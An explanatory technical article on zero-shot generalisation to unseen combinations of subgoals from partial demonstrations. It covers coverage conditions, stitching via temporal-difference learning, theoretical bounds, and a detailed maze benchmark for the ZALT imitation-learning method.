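# Zero-shot generalisation to unseen combinations of subgoals from partial demonstrations

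## The task, the demonstrations and the held-out test

Zero-shot generalisation to unseen combinations is a trained agent's ability to complete a task on its first attempt when it has met every part of the task before, but never in that combination. To test for this ability, researchers record an expert solving some of the tasks that an environment allows, train an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated figure in a maze, on the recordings, and then test it on some of the remaining tasks. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no demonstration of the new task and no further training or practice on it. Most papers call success on new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation; some call it combinatorial generalisation.

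Success on the held-out test is stronger evidence of generalisation when the agent was trained on a tenth of the tasks than when it was trained on nine tenths, because the test is harder. Which tasks the expert demonstrated also matters, even when their number is fixed.

### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's current observation, such as a camera image, to an action, such as turning left. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one policy can serve many tasks. At the same junction, it may return "left" when the goal is a red diamond and "right" when the goal is a blue one. The goal can be a position, a picture of the desired arrangement or a written instruction.

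A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, usually from an expert, which can be a person or a program. In *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, Jacobson and Xue (2026) used a planning program as the expert. It worked out routes on a simplified grid and then executed them in a 3D maze. They define a task as a pair (s₀, g), where s₀ is the agent's starting state and g is its goal. They train on a fixed set of demonstrations for some of these pairs and test on pairs that have no demonstrations in that set. Long tasks break down into subgoals, which are intermediate results such as opening a door or placing one object.

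According to *GCImOpt* (2026), learning a goal-conditioned policy by imitation requires datasets in which the expert solves several tasks. If every recording had the same goal, the data would not show how actions change with the goal, and the policy could ignore the goal input without increasing its training loss.

### Copying actions and estimating values

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy π to predict the expert's action a from the observation o and the goal g. Training makes the expert's actions more probable by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o, g) over all recorded moments.

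A common refinement is to change the goal label. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes goal-conditioned behavioural cloning as using later states from the same recording as goals for each recorded state and action. A run that passes through a key room on its way to a door therefore also shows how to reach the key room. One demonstration yields many start–goal pairs, but the start and goal of each pair still come from the same recording.

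Behavioural cloning trains an agent on the states that the expert visited. A small mistake, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, can take the agent to a state that the expert never entered, where its next action is less reliable and the error can grow. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself. Researchers call the set of states or combinations that occur in the training data the support, and everything else off-support. A test on new combinations uses off-support combinations by design, but only some of these tests also take the agent into off-support states.

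Other methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They estimate a value for each state and goal, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the agent reaches the goal with its third action from now, the present state has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent has good value estimates for the available actions, it can pick the action with the highest value.

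Two ways of estimating these values recur throughout the literature. Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of a recorded run, adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed a state, and moves the estimate towards that total. Temporal-difference learning looks only one step ahead and relies on the existing estimate for the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for a single goal as

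V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)],

where V is the estimated value, Sₜ the state at time t, Rₜ₊₁ the reward that follows, and α the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

The difference matters when two demonstrations cross. Suppose one run goes from the west door through a hallway to the blue diamond, and another goes from the east door through the same hallway to the red one. Monte Carlo learning gives the west door no value for the red goal, because the only run from that door ended at the blue diamond. Temporal-difference learning first gives the hallway a positive value for the red goal, based on the run from the east door, and later updates carry that value back to the west door. It can therefore join pieces of different demonstrations into a route that none of them contains, which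 researchers call stitching. The two methods differ this sharply only when the learner keeps a separate entry for every state. Neural networks give similar states similar values, and Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that this alone might let Monte Carlo methods recombine experience.

### Why the expert cannot show everything

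The agent must handle new combinations of subgoals because there are too many for an expert to demonstrate them all. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a simulated robot pick up one of 4 objects and put it into one of 4 containers, which makes 16 tasks. If the robot must also press one of 4 buttons, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Another of their task families, in which the robot places two different objects into two different containers, has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144. Each further choice among four options multiplies the total by four, so even with only a handful of things on the table, a job with six such choices would have 4,096 versions.

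The 64-task family has only twelve parts, however: four objects, four containers and four buttons. Four demonstrations can include them all, if the first uses object 1, container 1 and button 1, the second uses object 2, container 2 and button 2, and so on. When every part appears in some demonstration, the demonstrations have single-part coverage, which papers call marginal coverage. This condition is weak because object 1 always goes with container 1 in those four demonstrations, so a policy could learn to choose the container from the object's name alone. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in training data where two factors always change together, so the policy cannot learn that they vary independently.

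Pairwise coverage is stricter, requiring every object to appear with every container, every object with every button, and every container with every button. Since there are 16 object–container pairs and each task uses one of them, at least 16 tasks are necessary. Wang and colleagues give a set of exactly 16 in which each pair occurs once, leaving the other 48 tasks for the test. Many training sets are possible between 4 tasks and 64, and two sets of equal size can differ considerably in which starts, goals, subgoals or visited states their demonstrations share.

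### Three starts and twelve goals

The running example is Jacobson and Xue's maze test, which is small enough to write out in full. Their agent collects coloured diamonds from behind locked doors and delivers them to a barrel. A goal is an ordered pair of different colours, such as red then green. Four colours give 4 × 3 = 12 goals, and three starting positions give 36 start–goal pairs. Each starting position has successful demonstrations of six goals. In the table, S marks a seen pair and a dash marks a held-out one.

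| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0 | S | S | S | S | S | S | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Start 1 | – | – | – | – | S | S | S | S | S | S | – | – |
| Start 2 | S | S | – | – | – | – | – | – | S | S | S | S |

The demonstrations pair start 0 with goals 0 to 5, start 1 with goals 4 to 9, and start 2 with goals 8 to 11, 0 and 1. That gives 18 seen pairs and leaves 18 held out. Every start and every goal occurs in some successful demonstration, so the training data has single-part coverage.

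Any two starts have two goals in common: starts 0 and 1 share goals 4 and 5, starts 1 and 2 share goals 8 and 9, and starts 0 and 2 share goals 0 and 1. These six goals have demonstrations from two starts each. The other six (2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and 11) have a demonstration from only one start, so the agent has a single successful example of the goal in 12 of the 18 held-out pairs, or two thirds of the test cases.

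### What a test can hold out

Papers use "unseen task" for several quite different things. The maze makes it easy to tell them apart.

A test can hold out a start–goal pairing. For example, the expert has delivered red and then green from start 0, and the agent must do the same from start 1. The demonstrations include the whole order of keys, doors and diamonds, but none of them reaches this goal from start 1.

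A harder test holds out an ordered combination of subgoals. For example, no demonstration from any start delivers red and then green, although some deliver red first and others deliver green second. The table's column for that combination would be empty. Wang and colleagues' held-out tasks are of this type, because the robot has handled each task's object, container and button, but never all three in one task.

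The test can also require a longer sequence than any in the training data, such as delivering three diamonds when every demonstration stops at two. Each delivery is familiar, but the agent must track its progress for longer and has more chances to fail.

Finally, the test may contain a part that appears in no demonstration, such as a yellow diamond or a door that opens in a new way. The agent cannot solve this by recombining parts it has seen. It needs some resemblance between the new part and the old ones, or information from outside the demonstrations. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction for numerical settings of a simulator. If training has included a certain friction and a certain gravity, but never both at once, testing the two together is "combinatorial interpolation". Testing a friction beyond the range used in training is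 extrapolation.

Only the first three tests recombine familiar parts, and they are the subject here. The running example holds out only pairings, since the demonstrations include all 12 goals. We therefore could not tell from a good score on it whether the agent could deliver two diamonds in an order that no expert had shown, or deliver three diamonds.

### Where these tests come from

The idea of giving the goal to the policy as an input goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which studied agents whose goal changes while they act, as a delivery robot's does. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* sets out the method step by step. The agent keeps an estimate DG(s, a, g) of the number of steps from situation s to goal g if it begins with action a. After each move it corrects the estimate by looking one step ahead, which makes this a temporal-difference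 method. A single move can correct the estimates for every goal at once, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. This let the agent learn to reach changing goals from about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning, then the standard method, required. But the agent keeps its estimates in a table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal, which soon becomes too large to store or fill.

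Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a function that can fill in missing entries. They arranged known values in a grid with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and left many cells empty. They then fitted a short list of numbers to each row and each column so that multiplying a row's list by a column's list reproduced the known value in their shared cell. The same multiplication estimates the empty cells, including those for states and goals that never occurred together, so it directly tests held-out pairings. The quality of the resulting behaviour fell only gradually as the researchers emptied more cells. In one separate test of new goals, the training goals all lay in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the agent could still reach goals in the fourth. It had already encountered the fourth room's states during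 training, so only the goals there were new. The researchers supplied correct values for the known cells, which are more informative training data than recorded behaviour.

In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) gave an agent lists of instructions, such as "pick up the pig", instead of single goals. They trained it on lists of 4 instructions in a 3D world built with Minecraft and tested it on lists of 20. The agent completed 95% of the training lists, 75% of the long lists made of seen instructions, and 56% of the long lists with unseen instructions, which could combine a verb and an object that had appeared only separately in training.

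If the agent fails each instruction independently with the same probability, 95% success on 4 instructions implies 0.95⁵, or about 77%, on 20. The observed 75% is close to that, so the longer lists seem to have lowered the score mainly by giving the agent more chances to fail. On the same assumption, the failure rate per instruction roughly doubles, from 1.4% to 2.9%, when the lists include unseen instructions. The assumption is crude, but the calculation shows why scores on longer tasks should be compared with scores on short ones.

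Oh and colleagues also tested the agent on object types that were absent from training, using an instruction that required it to pick up some types and transform others. Success was 2.2% with ordinary training and 99.7% when the researchers added a training objective that specified which objects belonged together. When a part is wholly new, the researchers have to supply this kind of extra knowledge.

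In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) gave their agent a graph of each subtask's prerequisites and reward instead of an ordered list of instructions. The agent had to find a good order itself, such as getting a stone pickaxe before mining iron ore. None of the test graphs were used in training. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1, the agent scored 0.82 on new graphs of the same size as the training graphs and 0.53 on the largest graphs, which had six layers of dependencies rather than four.

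The agents in both of these studies learned by trial and error, with rewards. *Regression Planning Networks* (Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2019) instead trained a system on demonstrations of two-dish meals being made in a simulated kitchen. The system then planned three-course meals with more ingredients, with near-optimal results. It only had to learn the planning, because the demonstrations listed the intermediate goals and a ready-made controller carried out each step. An agent that learns only from observations and actions must find the reusable pieces of the task for itself.

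## Theory: what partial coverage can settle about unseen pairs

Half the cells of the maze table are empty. Any prediction for an empty cell depends on the seen cells and on some assumption about how starts and goals combine. Most of the theory is about which assumptions and seen cells together allow only one answer.

### A table that adds up

Let f(s, g) be a number that belongs to start s and goal g, such as the number of steps the expert needs. Suppose it is the sum of one amount that depends only on the start and another that depends only on the goal:

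f(s, g) = a(s) + b(g).

This would be true if every route passed through the same junction. Then a(s) would be the number of steps from the start to the junction, and b(g) would be the number from the junction to the completed goal.

Start 0 with goal 6 is a held-out pair. Start 1 has a demonstration of goal 6, and both starts have demonstrations of goal 4, so

f(0, 6) = f(0, 4) − f(1, 4) + f(1, 6).

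The right-hand side is a(0) + b(4) − a(1) − b(4) + a(1) + b(6), which simplifies to a(0) + b(6). If goal 4 takes 250 steps from start 0 and 230 from start 1, then start 0 is 20 steps further from the junction. So if goal 6 takes 260 steps from start 1, it must take 280 from start 0.

The general rule uses a graph with a point for each start and each goal, and a line joining the start and goal of each seen pair. The seen cells determine a missing cell exactly when a chain of lines links its start, s, to its goal. Alternately adding and subtracting the cells along that chain gives the missing value. If there is no chain, we can add any number c to a for every start reachable from s, including s itself, and subtract c from b for every reachable goal. The seen cells stay the same, because each line joins two reachable points or two unreachable ones. The missing cell changes by c, so it could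 have any value.

The maze has 3 + 12 = 15 points, and its 18 lines link them all, so under the additive assumption the seen cells determine all 18 missing ones. Fourteen lines would have been enough, and the four extra cells provide a check on the assumption. For example, f(0, 4) − f(1, 4) and f(0, 5) − f(1, 5) should both equal a(0) − a(1). If they differ by much, perhaps because start 0 has a shortcut to one of the diamonds, the table is not additive and the calculation for goal 6 is suspect.

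Short chains are also better than long ones when the numbers are noisy. If each cell has an independent error with variance σ², a three-cell chain has an error variance of 3σ². If starts 0 and 2 had no goal in common, predicting start 0 with goal 10 would take a five-cell chain through start 1, with an error variance of 5σ².

Each start could instead have four goals of its own: goals 0 to 3 for start 0, goals 4 to 7 for start 1, and goals 8 to 11 for start 2. The data would still have single-part coverage, but it would determine none of the 24 missing cells. For example, adding c to a(0) and subtracting it from b(0), b(1), b(2) and b(3) changes f(0, 4) by c but leaves all 12 seen cells unchanged. The same kind of shift can change any other missing cell. Two more demonstrations, such as start 0 with goal 4 and start 1 with goal 8, would link the three groups and determine the other 22 cells.

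The number of seen cells matters much less than their placement. Suppose starts 0 and 1 both have demonstrations of the first eleven goals, and start 2 has demonstrations of only the twelfth. These 23 seen cells determine none of the 13 missing ones.

### Connected support in published results

The same calculation works for more than two parts. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) represents each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a single one marking the value of each attribute. A missing combination lies in the "discrete affine hull" of the seen ones if its list is a weighted sum of their lists, with weights that add up to 1. The paper's example is a set of bird photographs that lacks water birds on land. The weights are +1 for land birds on land, −1 for land birds on water and +1 for water birds on water, as in the sum for goal 6.

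They assume that the probability of an image x with attributes z₁, z₂, … is proportional to exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂) − …). A model of this form that fits the seen combinations perfectly is also correct on the whole hull, and they prove that generalisation beyond the hull is impossible. Their models recognise attributes in images, but the same algebra applies to models that choose actions.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied a case where the parts interact in a more complicated way. A "teacher" network forms its weights for each task by adding up the weights of a few modules, and a "student" network of the same design must learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on every module,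 yet it can fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. It may have arranged its internal units in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6, because no training task combined modules from both groups. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 solves the problem.

Schug and colleagues call the missing condition connected support, which requires a chain of training tasks between any two training tasks, each sharing a module with the next. In the maze, where the modules are starts and goals, this is the chain rule from the additive table. They prove that the student generalises to every combination if the training tasks satisfy both single-part coverage and connected support, and that the number of training tasks needed then grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The theorem also assumes that the student has unlimited data on each training task, fits it perfectly, and is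 no larger than the teacher. A larger student could memorise the training tasks separately if it had a spare module for each one.

They also tested the condition in a small grid world, where an agent's preferences for coloured objects were sums of preference modules. The learner had to predict the value of each action under new sums. Its errors rose when the training tasks split the modules into separate clusters, even though it had seen about as many combinations. In the teacher–student tests, accuracy also fell when a task combined more modules than any training task had, so connected support does not ensure generalisation to larger combinations.

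Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) show in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that the need for connected support extends beyond this kind of student. When the support is disconnected, they can construct several teachers that agree on every training task but disagree on the held-out ones. No learner, whatever its size or training method, can tell from the data which of these teachers generated it.

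With connected support, Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks generalised once they had enough training tasks and enough units. This is more encouraging than the results of Schug and colleagues, whose ordinary networks failed where modular ones succeeded. Redhardt and colleagues varied the scale much more, and in most of their tests the network received a description of the task, whereas in the earlier tests it had to infer the task from examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Scores fell when some modules appeared only rarely in training, but not when some appeared very often. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network of moderate size can represent the general solution, but it is not known whether ordinary training is guaranteed to find it.

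*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) covers parts that vary continuously, such as an object's position. It starts from the same sum, f(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂), and extends it to other ways of combining the parts. Its theorem requires the training data to include every value of each part, with enough variety around each value to reveal that part's whole contribution. For example, if one shape always hides the same corner of another, adding more such data won't reveal the corner. The model must also be given the rule for combining the parts, and its output must be correct at one starting point, which fixes the constant that could otherwise shift between a and b.

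Building the rule into the network made a large difference in practice. Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw two shapes from a description, keeping one shape in a fixed form while the other varied. A score of 1 means perfect drawings, and 0 means no better than always producing the average image. A network without built-in structure scored 0.948 on the kinds of combination in its training data and −0.5 over all combinations. A network that drew each shape separately and then combined them scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two measures. Both networks had the same training data, so the difference came from the assumption built into the second.

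### Values that multiply

Because of discounting, values multiply where steps add up. With a single reward at the goal, the junction maze gives

V(0, 6) = V(0, 4) × V(1, 6) / V(1, 4).

This is the simplest case of the factorised value function of Schaul and colleagues, with one number for each start and each goal. Using more numbers can describe more complicated mazes, but leaves more to determine. If the maze needs two numbers per start and goal, the 18 seen cells in general no longer determine any of the missing ones. In such a table with three rows, some fixed weighted sum of the rows is zero in every column. No goal has demonstrations from all three starts, so the seen cells don't determine the weights, and different weights give different values for the missing cells.

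Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, give the general condition for recovering one missing block of a four-block table from the other three. The block diagonally opposite the missing one must have the same rank as the whole table, which roughly means that it must show every independent way in which the rows and columns differ. They point out that the classical results on completing tables assume that entries are missing at random. Held-out tasks often remove a whole block, which is harder to fill in.

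An agent does not need exact values, because it only has to rank its actions correctly. When Schaul and colleagues lengthened the lists, the resulting behaviour soon became optimal, while the errors in the values were still shrinking. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) notes that short lists can still express only linear relationships between states and goals, and lets the goal's list depend on the state as well. The network can then represent more value functions, but a list that depends on both state and goal is unknown for an unseen pair, so the algebra can no longer determine that pair's value.

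### Pairs that never occur in one recording

So far, each demonstration has counted as one cell in the table. But a demonstration also contains all the states between its start and its goal, and *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines combinatorial generalisation in terms of these intermediate states.

Suppose several experts produce the recordings. Expert h follows the policy βₕ, and the recordings do not carry the experts' names. A training pair consists of a state s and a later state g from the same recording. For the test pairs, Ghugare and colleagues form a pooled policy, which is what plain behavioural cloning without a goal would learn from all the recordings together:

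β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) p(h | s).

Here p(h | s) is the probability that expert h produced a recording that passes through s. The pooled policy in effect picks an expert afresh at every step. A test pair is a state s and a later state g on one of its runs. For a goal-conditioned policy π with success rate F(s, g), the combinatorial generalisation measure is

(average of F over test pairs) − (average of F over training pairs).

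A result near zero means the policy does about as well on pairs that arise from switching between experts as on pairs from single recordings.

The pooled policy can connect pairs of states that no recording connects, even though it visits each state exactly as often as the experts do on average. Ghugare and colleagues show this with a five-state example. One expert goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another goes from 2 through 3 to 5. Each provides half the recordings, and states 4 and 5 are final. No recording goes from 2 to 4, but the pooled policy turns towards 4 half the time when it reaches 3, so half of its runs from 2 end at 4.

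More data from the same two experts does not help. Even after a million recordings, the pair (2, 4) has not occurred, so the training loss of goal-conditioned behavioural cloning has no term for it. Any action the policy returns at state 2 for goal 4 fits the data equally well.

The policy's behaviour on the unseen pair depends on chance differences between training runs. In a similar five-state problem, where the unseen pair was (1, 4), Ghugare and colleagues trained ten copies of a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the expert's next action from the goal and the recent history. Three copies learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal, which happened to be correct for the unseen pair. The other seven learned to go right in every state when the goal was 4, and failed. Both rules match every recorded action. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the correct action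 in state 1 depended on the goal, all ten copies failed.

In a seven-state problem, all ten copies succeeded because the only shortcut available in the data also happened to work on the unseen pair. Without that shortcut, none succeeded. A held-out success can come from a rule that ignores half the input, so it is worth checking whether the policy's action changes when the goal does.

### Passing value back through a shared state

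Both experts pass through state 3, as both runs did through the hallway in the earlier example, so temporal-difference learning can solve the five-state problem. Take Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a, g) for each action and updates it from the best action in the next state. Keep the reward of 1 and the γ of 0.9, and let each update replace the old estimate completely. The first expert's step from 3 to 4 gives

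Q(3, right, 4) = 1.

The second expert's step from 2 to 3 then gives

Q(2, up, 4) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The agent now has a reason to go up from state 2 when its goal is state 4. A method that averages over the recorded actions instead of taking the best one would give lower but still positive values: 0.5 for state 3 and 0.45 for state 2.

The second update happens only if the learner considers goal 4 while processing a step from the second expert's recording. If it took goals only from later in the same recording, as goal-conditioned behavioural cloning does, it would never update the value of state 2 for goal 4. Kaelbling's method avoided this by updating the estimates for all goals after every move.

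State 2 also poses a risk because neither expert ever went right from there, so the data contains no value for that action. In a table, the action's estimated value stays at its initial zero. A neural network may estimate it at more than 0.9, and no recorded step would correct the mistake.

The step counts in this example also obey the chain rule from the additive table. With only the starts 1 and 2 and the final goals 4 and 5, the seen pairs (1, 4) and (2, 5) are unconnected. Counting state 3 as a start too adds the pairs (3, 4) and (3, 5), and now a chain exists:

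f(2, 4) = f(2, 5) − f(3, 5) + f(3, 4) = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

### A bound with three terms

Wang and colleagues derive a bound that, unlike these results, covers a robot policy trained with behavioural cloning on camera images, because it assumes almost nothing about the policy. Let l be the instruction, which names an object, a container and a button, let z be the context (the camera images and the robot's state), and let a be the action. The training data has distribution p and the test data has distribution q. The policy's loss on any example lies between 0 and M, and Δ is its average loss under q minus its average loss under p.

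Choose one part of the instruction, say the object l₁, and write r for the rest. Both distributions split into three factors, so that

p(z, a, l) = p(l₁) × p(r | l₁) × p(z, a | l),

and likewise for q. Now turn q into p by replacing one factor at a time. Each replacement changes the average loss by at most M times the total change in probability. Adding the three changes gives

|Δ| ≤ M × ( ‖q(l₁) − p(l₁)‖ + E‖q(r | l₁) − p(r | l₁)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ ),

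where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences in probability and E is an average over the training tasks. The first term measures the shift in single parts, the second the shift in how parts combine, and the third the shift in contexts and actions for a given instruction.

Suppose the test draws uniformly from all 64 tasks and training uses only the four "diagonal" tasks (object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on). Each object is equally common in training and test, so the first term is 0. For a given object, each of the 16 container-button combinations has probability 1/16 in the test, while a single combination has probability 1 in training. The second term is therefore (1 − 1/16) + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. In the 16-task pairwise design, each object appears with four combinations, each with probability 1/4, so the second term is 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5.

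The bounds of 1.875M and 1.5M are uninformative because the loss lies between 0 and M, so |Δ| cannot exceed M anyway. For balanced training sets like these, the second term falls below 1 only with more than 32 of the 64 tasks. A more careful derivation halves every term, since probability added in one place must be removed from another. This gives 0.9375M and 0.75M, which are M multiplied by the fractions of tasks held out, 60/64 and 48/64, so the bound still allows the policy to fail completely on every unseen task.

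Wang and colleagues connect the third term to the unfamiliar contexts that new combinations produce, but the term averages only over training instructions. It is therefore zero if the expert and the environment are the same in training and test, however unfamiliar the contexts of the unseen tasks are. It becomes positive if the test contexts come from the policy's own runs, because those contexts can drift from the expert's even on a seen task.

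Wang and colleagues also derive a version for policies that work in stages. Something outside the policy identifies the current stage, and the policy receives only the part of the instruction that belongs to it: the object while picking, the container while placing, the button while pressing. With Mᵢ as the maximum loss in stage i, the bound is

|Δ| ≤ Σᵢ Mᵢ × ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | lᵢ) − p(z, a | lᵢ)‖ ).

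The combination term is gone, but the combinations still affect what the robot sees. In the diagonal training set, the gripper always holds object 1 when the container is 1, whereas in the test it holds each of the four objects equally often. If the camera can tell the objects apart, the contexts during placing differ by (1 − 1/4) + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. The pairwise design removes this difference because every object appears with every container. During pressing, the camera can see which object is in which container, and the pairwise design includes only 4 of those 16 arrangements for each button, so the contexts again differ by 1.5. This difference may not matter, since the arrangement has no bearing on how to press a button, but the bound still includes it.

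Working in stages can also remove information that the policy needs. In Wang and colleagues' two-object tasks, the objects must go in different containers, but the instruction doesn't specify which container to use for the first object. A safe choice depends on which container the second object must go in. A policy that receives only the current part of the instruction lacks this information, whatever its training data includes.

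### What the learner has to assume

Wang and colleagues' policies had a 78.2% success rate on the 48 tasks that the pairwise design left out, far better than the bound requires. The data alone settles nothing about an unseen task, so something about the learner must account for this result. The table gives the smallest number of well-chosen training tasks that could settle all 64 under different assumptions.

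| Assumption | Fewest tasks |
|---|---|
| Each stage depends only on its own part of the instruction | 4 |
| Object, container and button each add their own amount | 10 |
| Every pair of parts also adds its own amount | 37 |
| No assumption | 64 |

The second row needs one task as a baseline and three more for the other options of each part, or 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The third row adds 9 independent amounts for each of the three kinds of pair, for a total of 37. The 16-task design is enough for the first two rows but not for the third, because it cannot separate the effect of an object–container pair from the effect of the button that goes with it. Good results from pairwise coverage therefore suggest that the parts in each pair interact little, or that the network learned to ignore most of the interactions.

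### Where the overlap lies

Two demonstrations can overlap by sharing a row or column of the task table, a visited state, or only a learned representation. One kind of overlap does not guarantee another.

In the five-state example, the two experts have different starts and goals, so there is no overlap in the task table, but their recordings share state 3, which is enough for temporal-difference learning. In the maze, tasks can overlap in the table without giving the agent anywhere to switch routes. Starts 0 and 1 both have demonstrations of goal 4, but the agent cannot switch between the two routes if they use different doors and meet only at the barrel with both diamonds delivered. It cannot work out a route from start 0 to goal 6 just from the fact that the route would take 280 steps.

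In a 3D maze, two recordings almost never contain exactly the same image, so the learner has to decide which states count as the same. Jacobson and Xue convert each observation and its recent history into a list of numbers, then group lists that lie close together. A group is a possible place to switch routes if the recordings enter it from at least two other groups or leave it for at least two. The network that produces the lists learns to predict what happens after each action, since states that look alike may lead to different outcomes. For example, a hallway looks much the same whether the agent has picked up the red key or the blue one. If the learner merges these two cases, it may plan a route that ends at a locked door, but if it separates equivalent states, it loses a connection that the recordings contain.

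The representation of the instruction matters too. Redhardt and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could recover a task's parts from a network's internal activity best in the networks that generalised best. In networks that failed, the parts were hard to recover from the deeper layers even when the input had listed them explicitly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that concerns only the model. The model's structure must match the task's, and its representation must be as compressed as possible without becoming ambiguous. That condition is hard to check in advance because the representation exists only after training, whereas anyone can count the shared starts and goals in a set of demonstrations beforehand.

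## A maze test with half of the start–goal pairs held out

Jacobson and Xue built the maze to test their imitation-learning method, ZALT (Zero-shot Agents from Latent Topologies). ZALT turns the demonstrations into a map of the points where routes meet or split, and plans across it. It completed about 10 of the 18 held-out pairs, while the best of four other methods completed one. This is good evidence that an agent can join pieces of different demonstrations in a task of about 200 steps. The other methods also failed on nearly all the pairs that the expert had demonstrated, so their results are poor evidence that they cannot join pieces in this way.

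### The maze and its rules

The maze has a barrel in its main room, four keys in a key room, and four diamonds, each behind its own locked door. Keys and diamonds come in the same four colours, and each door needs two keys:

| Diamond behind the door | Keys that open the door |
|---|---|
| Red | Red and blue |
| Blue | Red and green |
| Green | Blue and purple |
| Purple | Green and purple |

The agent can hold only one key at a time, so opening a door takes two trips, with the keys used in either order. The first correct key partly opens the door, and the second makes it disappear. Using a key consumes it, but the key room always has another of the same colour. The agent then fetches the diamond, drops it in the barrel and starts on the next diamond. A complete task takes four trips with keys and two with diamonds. The run fails if the agent tries a wrong key, deposits a wrong diamond or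 reaches 400 steps. Jacobson and Xue describe this step limit as almost double what the longest tasks need.

The agent has six actions: step forward, step back, turn left, turn right, pick up, and use. Each step covers one grid cell and each turn is 90 degrees. The agent receives a small colour image from its own viewpoint and a list of the diamonds already in the barrel. Neither shows what the agent is carrying, so it has to remember what it picked up. For example, the red diamond's door looks the same whether the agent holds the blue key or the green key, but using the blue key helps to open the door, while using the green key ends the run.

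### Successful and failed demonstrations

The planning program produced one successful demonstration for each of the 18 seen pairs. The training data also contains 120 failed demonstrations, in which the expert deliberately tries a wrong key, delivers the second diamond first, or delivers a diamond that is not part of the goal, either straight away or after a correct first delivery. Jacobson and Xue listed 13 such mistakes for each seen pair, 234 in total, and drew 120 at random.

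All the failures come from attempts at seen pairs, and Jacobson and Xue state that none contains a successful beginning of a held-out task. This claim is hard to reconcile with the mistakes they list. Suppose that, from start 0, red then blue is a seen goal and green then red is held out. The expert could fail at red then blue by delivering green first. To do this, it must fetch the keys for the green diamond's door, open the door and carry the diamond to the barrel, which is also the correct first half of green then red. Some held-out tasks may therefore be less new to the agent than they appear from the 3-by-12 table.

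### How ZALT finds hubs

ZALT starts by training an encoder, a network that turns the current observation and up to 75 steps of history into a list z of 64 numbers. It trains two more networks at the same time. Network M predicts the next list from the current list and the action a, and network D reconstructs the next observation s from that prediction. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors,

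‖M(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² and ‖D(M(zₜ, aₜ)) − sₜ₊₁‖²,

with extra terms for the contents of the barrel and for whether the run has ended.

To keep these errors low, the encoder has to distinguish the blue key from the green one at the red diamond's door, which it can do only from the history. The history is probably long enough, because six trips in a task of about 200 steps average 33 steps each, less than half of the 75 steps it covers.

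Memory also makes stitching harder. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, point out that two runs have different histories even when they pass through the same place. A learner that treats every history as a separate state therefore finds no overlap between the runs, and Hong et al. prove that in the worst case the data it needs grows exponentially with task length. They recommend learning a compact summary of the history that keeps only what matters for choosing actions. ZALT's encoder is an attempt at such a summary. Jacobson and Xue limit how far back the training signal travels, which makes it harder for the encoder to recognise which demonstration it is processing and treat each one separately.

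ZALT next groups moments whose lists match to within 0.001. A group becomes a hub if demonstrations converge or diverge there, or if one starts or ends there. ZALT then draws an arrow from one hub to another only where some demonstration went directly between them, so it never plans a transition that the expert did not demonstrate.

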